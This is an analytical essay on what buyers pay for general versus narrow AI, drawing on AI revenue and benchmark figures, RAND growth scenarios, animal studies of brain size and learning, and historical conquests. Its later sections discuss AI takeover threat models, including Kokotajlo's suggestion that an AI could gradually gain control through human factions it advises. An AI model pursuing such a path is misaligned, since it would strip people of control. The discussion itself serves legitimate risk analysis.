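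The biggest known use is writing software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by February 2026, according to the investment site InterCapital. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the company's total at $14 billion that month, so Claude Code brought in about 18% of it.

Coding's true share of Anthropic's revenue was probably higher, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' products, and those sales don't count as Claude Code revenue. The 18% is also out of date, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since the start of the year. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) gives Claude 54% of the enterprise coding market, but that figure doesn't measure how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding.

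Spending on other office work looks much smaller. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users of Claude's business version who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month on average. At that rate, a customer would need more than 110 such users to reach $100,000 a year. Anthropic has over 11,900 customers above that level, so many of them probably pay for heavy coding, for products built on Claude, or for very large staffs. But Anthropic says that companies adopted Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage, and that adoption may turn into revenue later.

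The Irish Times describes Anthropic and its rivals as still searching for a much bigger market beyond coding. It cites former analyst Henry Blodget's calculation that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. The slowdown could also be due to seasonal effects or stronger competition from OpenAI, and one weak quarter isn't enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

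Even if coding brought in most of the money, breadth could still matter to buyers. A programmer who asks for payroll software needs a model that understands tax rules, holidays and unclear instructions from the finance department. A model that knew only programming languages might write neat code that calculates the wrong pay. The decisive test would be to offer customers, at the same price, a coding specialist and a general model that write equally good software. Revenue figures don't measure the value of breadth separately, because the laboratories sell it in the same product as coding skill.

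Coding skill is also valuable to the laboratories in a way that doesn't appear in their sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A laboratory with such a plan would have a reason to pay for skill at AI research even if no customer bought it.

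### The price of speed and the price of quality

Sellers sometimes offer the same model at two speeds, and the difference in price is what buyers pay for speed alone. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price ($150 instead of $25 per million output tokens) for up to 2.5 times the output speed.

Suppose an answer is 2,000 tokens long and the normal speed is 50 tokens a second. The normal answer takes 40 seconds and costs 5 cents. The fast one takes 16 seconds and costs 30 cents. The buyer pays 25 cents to save 24 seconds, or about $37.50 for each hour saved. That is a reasonable price when a well-paid programmer is waiting, but a poor one for a report that nobody will read until morning.

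Better answers also cost more, even though they usually take longer. In late 2025, Anthropic charged five times as much per token for its larger, slower model, Claude Opus 4.5, as for its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Both accept roughly the same range of requests, so buyers who choose Opus are mainly paying extra for better decisions. List prices don't show how many buyers make that choice.

In Pan and colleagues' video game tests, GPT-6.1-sol, the slower model, cost about 51 cents per task and Jev about one cent. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol scored about 16 points more, so each additional point cost about 3 cents. It would be worth buying for a customer who values a point at ten cents. With the games running, it scored 12 points less than Jev while costing about 50 cents more per task.

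Prices for a given quality are also falling. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI priced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as invoice processing, 50% below two of its other models. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. After a cut of that size, the seller earns the same revenue only if customers run about 1.7 times as many tasks, so revenue can stall while use of general models keeps growing quickly.

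### Small models for easy work

A buyer can use software called a router to send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. At the prices from the game tests, 1,000 requests would cost $510 on the expensive model alone. If the router sent 800 easy ones to the cheap model, the bill would be $110.

Mistakes reduce the saving. If the cheap model fails on 40 of the 800 requests that the expensive one would have got right, the firm saves $10 for each extra failure. A firm that sorts holiday photos would accept that, but one that checks insurance claims might lose far more than $10 on each mistake.

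Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that most steps in an agent's work are narrow and repetitive. An agent that books travel, for example, may spend most of its calls pulling dates out of emails and putting them in the format that an airline's software expects. They estimated that small, specialised models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three open-source agents make to large models. They based these estimates on reading how the agents work, and did not replace the models and measure the results.

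Chen and colleagues' tests partly support this argument. On single questions, Jev came within nine percentage points of the most accurate large model, a gap many buyers could accept for a much lower price. But small models of its type almost always failed at long tasks. Buyers might sensibly use a large model for planning and small ones for the routine steps. The seller of the large model would then earn money from only a minority of the calls, though perhaps the ones buyers would pay the most for.

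Some buyers may also use a large model to build cheap competitors to it. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint suggests that these probably include AI laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers. That 5% to 7% would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its revenue in the first nine months. The general model is a teacher for such buyers, as GPT-6.1-sol was for Jev, and they may need it less once their own model is trained.

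### Measures of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) directly tested how much paid work general models can do. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations turned pieces of their real work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. On a public set of 220 tasks, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

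Mazeika and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including animations, building designs and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers almost 29 hours on average. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six.

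Both sets of scores are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, but the scores are still useful for comparing the two tests. GDPval's tasks take an expert about seven hours on average and come with full instructions and the necessary files, so the model never has to find out what the client wants. The freelance projects are longer and include a lot of visual work, where one bad file can ruin the delivery. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete only about 12% of 20-step projects without an error.

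A success rate also has to be high enough to make up for the time spent checking. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, checking the model's attempt takes one hour, and the expert redoes every failure from scratch. At a 71% success rate, the expert spends about three hours per task on average and saves four. At 2.5%, the expert spends nearly eight hours, which is longer than doing the task without the model. The expert breaks even at about 14%, so small gains in quality are worth something to this buyer only above that point.

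Breadth matters in these tests because one model attempts every occupation. But a customer who needs only nursing care plans doesn't benefit from a model's skill at legal briefs. GDPval's average measures the range of customers a laboratory could serve, which is worth more to the seller than to any one buyer.

### Spending without much effect on earnings

Many firms pay for AI but can't yet point to a return. McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37% of firms reported any effect on earnings before interest and taxes. That share had changed little from a year earlier, even though the share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% over the same period.

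This is weaker evidence against AI's value than it may appear, because a small gain can be hard to trace through a large company's accounts, and competition can pass the benefit to customers through lower prices. If every accounting firm prepares tax returns in half the time and halves its fees, clients gain but the firms' profits may not change. Still, the survey shows that many firms buy before they have proof of a return, and their spending could fall if they never get it.

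MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the upper figure, developers did more than twice as much coding per release as before. Some of the extra code may have made each release better. The rest may have been held up by work that AI did not speed up, such as deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing to publish it, as Amdahl's law would predict.

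Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. Its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint, while revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. The periods differ, and revenue depends on far more than code, but lines of code are still a poor measure of what customers will pay for.

Buyers spend the most on coding, which is also where output has lagged furthest behind activity in these figures. If the surrounding work is holding output back, a system that could also test, plan and talk to users would be worth much more than a better coding specialist. But neither would help much if people don't want more software, and the fact that downloads haven't risen is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

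### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Current sales may be a poor guide to what buyers would pay for a system that could do everything a worker does. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates what such systems could add to an economy between 2025 and 2045. It compares two extreme scenarios. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that help people work. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, work without supervision and increase in number as long as there are computers to run them.

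The difference appears in the equation for total output. In Tool World it is

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

where K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and α is capital's share of output, about one third. In Agent World it is

Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

where N is the number of AI agents and ω is how many human workers each one can replace, from 1 to 10. If the agents together did as much work as all the people, labour would double. Output would rise by about 59% even before anyone built more machines or invented anything.

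The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware. Sytsma assumes that society spends between 0.3% and 10% of output on hardware, and that the price of hardware falls 15% a year, to about 4% of its 2025 level by 2045. After a takeoff date between 2026 and 2030, each unit of hardware can also support more agents as the price falls. In the strongest version of this effect, a dollar spent on hardware in 2045 supports over 600 times as many agents as a dollar spent in 2025.

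Agents also work as researchers, so technology improves faster. In Tool World, AI makes researchers more productive, but the human population still limits how many there are.

Sytsma ran the model many times with randomly chosen assumptions. On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and its economy ended up three to four times as large. The median difference in growth was only 2.6 points. If an economy growing steadily at 2% a year gained an extra 2.6 points, it would be about 1.7 times as large after 20 years as it would have been otherwise. With an extra 3.8 points, it would be about 2.1 times as large. The three-to-fourfold average therefore comes from a minority of runs with explosive growth, in some of which Agent World's economy became thousands of times larger or more.

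The results depended most on how much society invested in computing and how many agents each unit of hardware could run. Growth took off only once agents did nearly all the research. When they made up 10% to 50% of researchers, the gains were small. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, which had inefficient agents and little hardware.

Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. Human population limits growth in Tool World, but Agent World can escape that limit, so its faster growth is unsurprising, as Sytsma acknowledges. The model also assumes that agents are safe and can replace people perfectly, and that the change causes no unemployment or political resistance. Jobs that legally require a human signature would weaken the assumption of perfect replacement.

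The bigger problem for judging the value of generality is that the two worlds differ in two ways. Agent World's systems are general and autonomous, while Tool World's are narrow and dependent on people. The comparison leaves out a world with thousands of kinds of narrow agents that work without supervision. If those agents could together cover most jobs and most research, the economy might get much of the extra growth without any general systems. The 3.8 points estimate the value of replacing human labour, and generality is one possible way to do that.

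Sytsma also estimates that bringing Agent World forward by one year would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP, with a lot of uncertainty. Choosing Tool World until 2045 would be better if its other benefits, such as safety, were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. An AI company would receive only part of these gains to society, and competition could make that part small, as the falling prices for current models suggest.

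### Races, models and wages

The sums of money in this debate differ by factors of hundreds or thousands:

| Sum | Dollars a year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Latency arbitrage in share markets | 5 billion | Estimated trading gains before the cost of equipment |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | 108 billion | Sales at the third-quarter pace, before costs |
| Four largest firms' capital spending | 725 billion | Plans for 2026, for all purposes |
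| World labour income | about 59 trillion | Half of world GDP |

The last row is a rough estimate, based on Mint's figure of $118 trillion for world GDP and on most estimates that workers receive about half of income. At the third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic take in as much in 17 days as all share-market latency races yield in a year, but their revenue is still less than 0.2% of workers' pay worldwide.

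These figures don't show that buyers value generality 20 times as much as speed. The money in a latency race is a transfer between traders that depends on the exchange's rules, and the estimate leaves out every use of speed outside share trading, from braking systems to Anthropic's fast mode. The laboratories' revenue also includes payments for speed and a large but uncertain amount for coding. It would be fairer to compare what the same customer pays for a faster answer, a better answer and a wider range of answers in one kind of work.

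World labour income is a poor measure of the market for general AI too. It includes wages for nursing, building and driving, which need a body as well as a mind. A system that did a job for a tenth of the wage would also earn its seller only a tenth of what the workers had earned, unless people bought more of the work at the lower price. They would have to buy ten times as much for the seller to match the workers' earnings. That could happen with legal advice, which many people go without because of the cost. It is much less likely with tax returns, since most people need only one a year.

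## What do evolution and human conquest show about the value of intelligence?

A brain uses food, slows an animal's growth and reduces the number of offspring it has, even if the animal never faces a problem that requires much thought. Biologists judge whether a brain's benefits justify these drawbacks by fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants an animal leaves. If more intelligence always raised fitness, natural selection would probably have made most species clever by now. Most aren't, which suggests that the drawbacks often outweigh the benefits.

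Breeding experiments give the clearest evidence, because researchers choose which animals become parents and can compare the descendants with a control group. Comparisons between wild species cover many more kinds of animal, but species differ in so many ways that something other than brain size may explain the results.

### Fruit flies bred to learn

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies to be better learners. They gave the flies two foods to lay eggs on, one flavoured with orange and the other with pineapple, and made one bitter. A few hours later they offered both foods without the bitterness, and raised the next generation from eggs laid on the food that had never been bitter. Flies that remembered which food to avoid therefore left more descendants. From about the fifteenth generation, the flies clearly avoided the food that had been bitter.

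This ability had a drawback. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) found that larvae from the learning populations competed less well for scarce food than larvae from the control populations. The result held across several separately bred populations, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one of them. Larvae don't lay eggs and had no use for the skill, so the drawback came from having the ability, not from using it.

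The trade-off also appears in reverse. *Constitutive and Operational Variation of Learning in Foraging Predatory Mites* describes an experiment by Kolss and Kawecki in which flies that had adapted to poor food survived better and developed faster than other flies, but learned less well. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young, though the difference disappeared with age.

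Faster learning doesn't always have such large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps bred for fast learning with control wasps and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves, body size or number of eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that the fast-learning line gradually lost its advantage once the researchers stopped selecting for it, as it would if fast learning slightly reduced fitness. The drawbacks may depend on the species, or on which genes selection changed.

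### Guppies with larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and his team bred guppies, small fish from Trinidad, for brain size. They ran the experiment three times in parallel, with 75 starting pairs each time. After each pair had bred, the team measured the parents' brains. They bred from the offspring of the 20% of pairs with the largest brains for their body size, and separately from the offspring of the 20% with the smallest. The two groups' brains differed in size by 9% after two generations and, in males, by nearly 14% after three.

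*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes a learning test for female fish. Each fish saw a card with two symbols on one side of its tank and a card with four on the other, and always found food beside the same number. The researchers then removed the food and recorded which card the fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better, but large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

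Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, doubted that the test measured learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn, or that the large-brained ones might simply have preferred four symbols. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no other food during the experiment and all ate every day, and that tests of untrained fish from the same populations had found no significant preference. Kotrschal and colleagues later found that large-brained males learned a maze faster when the reward was access to females.

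The benefit of a larger brain has limits. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, female guppies learned which of two colours led to a reward, and the experimenters then switched the rewarded colour ten times. A fish that grasps the pattern should make fewer mistakes before adjusting to each new switch. Large-brained guppies had beaten small-brained ones at several separate tasks, but brain size did not predict which fish adopted the better strategy in this one. This test comes closer to measuring general intelligence than the earlier tasks, because it measures whether an animal gets better at learning.

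Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues then tested whether the larger brains kept fish alive (*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, 2015). They built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, half with large brains and half with small. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, a fish that hunts guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week for another 13 weeks. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm kept 60 guppies until they died, in individual tanks with plenty of food and no predators (*Large brains, short life*, 2019).

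| | Small-brained guppies | Large-brained guppies |
|---|---|---|
| Females surviving the predator | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Males surviving the predator | 40.0% | 38.3% |
| Average lifespan in a safe tank | 1,274 days | 1,044 days |

Large-brained females were about 15% more likely than small-brained ones to survive the predator. The difference between the males was small and not statistically significant. Large-brained males are more colourful, so they may be easier to see, which could cancel out any benefit from being cleverer.

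If large-brained females produced 13% fewer offspring, that would cancel out the 15% gain in survival, and they would leave no more descendants than small-brained ones. Their shorter lifespan would hardly matter in a stream with a predator, because about half the fish there were dead before they were a year old and few would have lived long enough to die of old age. In a safe tank, a large brain helps little, and large-brained fish still die 230 days earlier on average.

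Machines face the same basic trade-off, but a guppy has to feed its brain all day, while a firm can switch off a large model or send easy requests to a small one. Intelligence is therefore less of a burden for machines that face hard problems only occasionally than it is for animals. A drone with a limited battery is more like the guppy, because every gram of computer it carries shortens its flight.

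### Quick bees and careful bees

Bumblebees choose between flowers thousands of times in their lives, so they are a good test of speed against accuracy. *Speed–accuracy tradeoffs in animal decision making* (Chittka, Skorupski and Raine, 2009) reports that bees that choose quickly between similar colours make more mistakes than bees that take their time. When researchers penalise mistakes, all the bees become more accurate and most slow down. If the colours are easy to tell apart, taking more time does not make them more accurate.

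When a bee makes a mistake, it usually just lands on an empty flower and wastes a moment, so careless foraging can be the better strategy. Honeybees that chose quickly and inaccurately collected nectar faster than careful ones when many of the flowers contained a reward. Mistakes can also lead a bee to a better kind of flower.

Crab spiders can match the colour of the flowers where they wait for bees. After meeting hidden spiders, bees fly more slowly and scan flowers for nearly twice as long as they need to spot an obvious spider. Bees thus take longer to decide when the stakes are higher, much as they would if they weighed the value of further computation. According to Chittka and colleagues, mammals seem to have a hybrid of two systems for detecting predators. An old, fast one triggers fear on poor evidence, while a newer one in the cortex gathers information more slowly and judges it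 better.

Two field studies disagree about whether learning quickly helps bees collect food. Raine and Chittka (2008), in *The correlation of learning speed and natural foraging success in bumble-bees*, trained 15 bees from each of 12 colonies to look for sugar in yellow artificial flowers instead of blue ones, which bees naturally prefer. Bees from the fastest-learning colony needed 15 choices on average to cut their errors by 80%, and bees from the slowest needed 71. They then let the colonies forage in east London and weighed the bees before and after 4,394 trips. The slowest-learning colonies brought in 40% less nectar per hour than the fastest.

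In *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees*, Evans, Smith and Raine (2017) gave 85 bees a similar test, attached radio tags to them, and released them in Surrey. Forty-nine became regular foragers and made 4,619 trips. Fast and slow learners collected food at about the same rate and made about as many trips per day, but the slow learners foraged on more days, so they collected more over their lifetimes. Almost all the bees seemed to forage until they died, so the fast learners probably died sooner. This would fit the shorter lives of the large-brained guppies.

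Raine and Chittka compared colony averages and used different bees in the laboratory and the field. Evans and colleagues later followed the same bees from the laboratory to the field, so their study is better evidence about individuals. The landscapes also differed, and learning may be more useful in a city with scattered gardens than in countryside where flowers are easy to find. Neither study changed how well bees learned, so something other than learning might explain either result.

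Honeybees use the waggle dance to show other bees where to find food, and research suggests that the dance's value depends on the landscape. When researchers disrupted the dance in tropical forests, where good flowers are scattered and short-lived, colonies collected less food. In temperate habitats with plentiful flowers, the disruption made no difference.

### Larger brains in unfamiliar places

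If intelligence is most useful in unfamiliar conditions, larger-brained species should do better when they arrive somewhere new. People have unintentionally tested this many times by releasing animals outside their native range. In 2005, Daniel Sol and colleagues studied records of more than 600 bird introductions and found that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish a lasting population.

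Other groups of animals mostly show the same pattern. Mammals do, and *Smart Moves* found it for reptiles and amphibians in six of seven regions. In the seventh, Australasia, the smaller-brained species did better, possibly because food there is too scarce to fuel a large brain. Kotrschal and colleagues cite a study that found no link between brain size and success in fish.

Cities and changeable climates are similar tests. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* links larger brains to birds' success in moving into cities. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) compared over 1,200 bird species and found that larger-brained species tended to live where plant growth varies more over time. The history of these species suggests that their brains grew after they moved to more seasonal regions,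 but their brains may already have been large.

The evidence from islands is mixed. *How to behave when marooned* reviews two comparisons of birds. Across more than 1,900 species, island species had larger brains, but among 40 species of crow and raven, brain size didn't predict which had colonised islands. Crows all have large brains for birds, so the differences among them may have been too small to matter.

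These comparisons are the closest biology comes to measuring the value of generality, because the animals faced problems that their ancestors had not. They support the argument that breadth is worth most when nobody can list the tasks in advance. However, engineers can build a new narrow system in weeks when conditions change, while small-brained birds have to cope with the brains they have until their descendants evolve.

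### Why there are still grouse and bacteria

Even in changeable places, a large brain is only one way to survive. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out that grouse live all year in harsh, changeable places despite having small brains. Such birds tend to be large, to raise many young, and to eat tough plants that are available even in winter. A grouse can eat pine needles, so it doesn't need a crow's ability to work out where to find food in the snow.

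Simple organisms also gain from breeding early. Suppose two kinds of animal each breed once and leave four surviving offspring. One breeds at a year old, while the other needs two years to grow a larger brain. After ten years with unlimited food, one early breeder has about a million living descendants, and one late breeder has 1,024. The late breeder would have to leave 16 surviving offspring to keep up. Small-brained guppies grow faster when young, though the difference is much smaller than in this example.

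*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the total mass of carbon in each kind of living thing. By this measure, bacteria outweigh humans by more than 1,000 to one, and humans and their livestock outweigh all wild mammals by more than 20 to one. Humans have taken most of the land and food that other large mammals need, but they have hardly reduced the number of bacteria, which live mostly on things that people don't use.

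Outcompeting others therefore seldom means replacing them everywhere. A more intelligent species can drive out those that need the same resources and leave the others alone, or even feed them, as people feed their gut bacteria. Similarly, a general AI system could take over office work while thermostats and trading programs stayed in use.

### Individual brains or shared culture

Humans are the best example of an intelligent species that overtook its rivals, but people disagree about why. In 2008, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same basic plan, yet chimpanzees have built nothing like a civilisation. He argued that if a fairly small change in brains had such large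 effects, a modest improvement in an AI system's design might too.

Hanson gave more credit to culture. In his view, our ancestors pulled ahead once they could reliably copy each other's discoveries, so that each generation started with more knowledge than the last. People are capable, he thought, mostly because they draw on a huge stock of useful knowledge that many others built up over a long time. One AI project would struggle to build that much knowledge alone and would do better by trading with others.

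The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), using experiments by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes. On a task that required using a stick to reach a reward, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with only 23% of the children. The test of social learning was to solve a problem by copying someone who had just shown how, and most of the children got full marks while most of the apes scored zero.

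A child of that age already has a much larger brain than an adult chimpanzee, so Henrich concludes that the main human advantage is learning from others. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. The apes had to copy a human, while the children watched a member of their own species. The children's brains were also still developing, and adults would easily beat chimpanzees at the physical problems. But testing adults wouldn't settle the matter, because they have spent decades learning from other people.

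Henrich also describes how intelligent adults fare without the right culture. In 1861, the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. Local Aboriginal people ate nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers ate large amounts of it without following all the preparation steps, and both died. Their companion King went to live with the Aboriginal people and survived. The explorers' brains were as good as anyone's, but they could not work out in a few weeks what the local people had learned over many generations.

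Culture can't be the whole explanation either. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have the same books and teachers as the children, but they don't learn to read. Something in the human brain makes it possible to absorb culture. Yudkowsky and Hanson could both accept this and still disagree about what it implies. If there is a threshold at which knowledge starts to build on itself, a small improvement in the brain could have an enormous effect, as it did in the earlier calculation where each ability led to r new ones and r was close to 1. But the effect would come through culture and take a long time to build up.

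Language models already have much of that culture, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. Rival companies can use much of the same writing, so it gives none of them a lasting lead. But AI systems can also share new skills by copying them directly, which neither apes nor children can do, so we can learn little from Henrich's evidence about how fast machines could accumulate knowledge.

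### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

When human societies fight each other, both sides have similar brains, so the winner's advantage must come from something else. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three European conquests to argue that a small force can take over a large region with only a modest advantage. He is answering the view that an AI system could take over only if it had more power than everyone else combined. He adds that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

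Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Both took an emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and had taken several by 1513.

Kokotajlo thinks technology was only part of the reason the conquistadors won. Steel armour, horses and guns helped in Mexico and Peru, but armoured men could still die and gunpowder was scarce. Afonso's enemies had gunpowder too, and sometimes more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had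 experience of conquest. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent generations capturing ports and building forts around Africa.

If he is right, the advantage came from accumulated experience, so the conquests support Hanson and Henrich's side at least as much as Yudkowsky's. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI system the same benefit as experience. The fate of Burke and Wills is a reason to doubt this, but a machine could practise in simulations or read thousands of accounts of earlier conflicts.

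Critics replied that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success. The order of events in Mexico partly supports them. Cortés captured the emperor before smallpox struck, but the people of the capital, Tenochtitlán, then drove him out with heavy losses. He took the city only in 1521, after smallpox had killed many people and caused chaos. The Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. After reading three long histories, he withdrew the limit and said his original claims were correct.

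Afonso is the best case for dropping the limit, since neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he wanted only to hold ports, a much smaller aim than governing an empire, and he didn't get all the ports he wanted. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, so merchants could still use one of the main routes he had hoped to close. His career shows that a small force can gain a strong position in a region's trade, but not that it can rule the region.

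The small number of Spaniards is misleading because they had local allies. In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many of whom wanted to end Aztec rule. One could describe the war as a revolt that the Spaniards joined and later took over, when they broke their treaties with their allies. Kokotajlo sees the alliances as part of the conquistadors' skill. He suggests that an AI takeover might also begin as a conflict between groups of people, one of which takes advice from AI systems and gradually loses control to them.

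Both descriptions can be true, but they lead to different predictions. If the Spaniards' skill created the alliances, a capable newcomer could do the same almost anywhere, but if the alliances depended on hatred of the Aztecs, the newcomer would first have to find a society that was already divided. Such societies are common, so this condition weakens Kokotajlo's argument without defeating it.

To estimate how often a small advantage is enough for conquest, a historian would need to count all the conquistadors' expeditions, including failed and little-known ones. Kokotajlo denies choosing only the successes, and says the conquistadors did not have many failures for each victory. But Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, later took about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. He had similar weapons to Cortés and came from the same culture.

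A contest between AI systems would differ from the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs most in how quickly each side could copy the other. The Aztecs hadn't known that the Spaniards existed, and they could not learn to make steel or breed horses in the two years or so they had to respond. AI companies watch each other closely, buy similar chips and can train their models on a rival's answers, so a modest lead might not last long. But a company with a better AI system could run thousands of copies of it within days, while Cortés had to wait for ships to bring more Spaniards.

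The Incas learned to fight the invaders. A few years after Pizarro arrived, his puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But by then the Spaniards had local allies and held the capital, Cuzco, which he could not retake. Spain did not complete its control of the region until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro captured an emperor in a single ambush.

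## Could a competitive edge become a decisive one?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to dominate the world. A company that outsells every rival must still obey the courts, pay its suppliers and worry about the next good product. A decisive strategic advantage would free it from these constraints. The holder could be a company, a government or an AI system acting for itself. Whether ordinary competition could produce such a lead depends partly on how machines might come to exceed people.

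### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom calls an intellect superintelligent if it greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field that matters. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his third chapter, describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves with more minds or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

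Each form of superintelligence has its own weakness. To a mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a person's, a six-week wait for a permit would feel like 115 years, so a speed superintelligence would gain most from work it could do entirely inside a computer. A collective superintelligence does best on jobs that can be split into parts, and it may struggle with a proof that a single mind has to hold in view at once.

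All three forms of superintelligence are general by definition. A trading program that wins races in microseconds is therefore not a speed superintelligence, and Stockfish is not a quality superintelligence, however well it plays chess. A company that runs a hundred thousand copies of one language model is closer to the collective form, although the copies will tend to make the same mistakes.

### From a better product to domination

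A firm that earns more in one market can come to dominate everyone only if its lead keeps growing, its gains carry over into other fields, and its rivals can't copy it or combine against it.

A lead grows only if the leader keeps growing faster than everyone else. Suppose a firm controls 1% of an economy's resources while the rest of the economy grows by 20% a year. If the firm also grows by 20%, its share will stay at 1%. At 30% a year it would control half the resources after about 57 years, and at 100% after nine. Such a difference in growth can last in few markets. The fastest traders in Stockholm stayed ahead for years, but a firm that won every latency race in the world's share markets would collect only about $5 billion a year, on Aquilina and colleagues' estimate, and would gain nothing more by becoming even faster.

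AI research may have a much higher ceiling, because a better AI system can help build the next one. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. In such a loop, a lead can stay the same in months but grow much larger in capability. A laboratory six months ahead has 2.8 times its rival's capability on some measure if that capability doubles every four months, and 64 times if it doubles every month.

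Skill is harder to transfer between fields than money. Stockfish's long run of titles has given it no advantage outside chess. A trading firm can spend its profits on data centres or lobbyists, but it pays the same prices as everyone else. A system that was equally good at research, persuasion and military planning could use a success in one to help with the others, so generality matters more for gaining a decisive edge than it does in most product markets.

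Rivals who are each weaker than the leader may still match it together. A company twice as strong as each of four rivals has only a third of the total strength, and would need to be more than four times as strong as each to exceed their combined strength. The standard counterexample is Kokotajlo's conquistadors, who won without being stronger than their opponents, but they depended on local allies and on opponents who did not unite in time. AI companies can also copy each other, as the customers who train their own models on Claude's answers seem to be doing.

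### Does intelligence bring power?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that a machine would gain much power by surpassing one person's intelligence. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an ordinary American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's power comes from what other people have discovered, shared and built, which is close to Henrich's view of human success.

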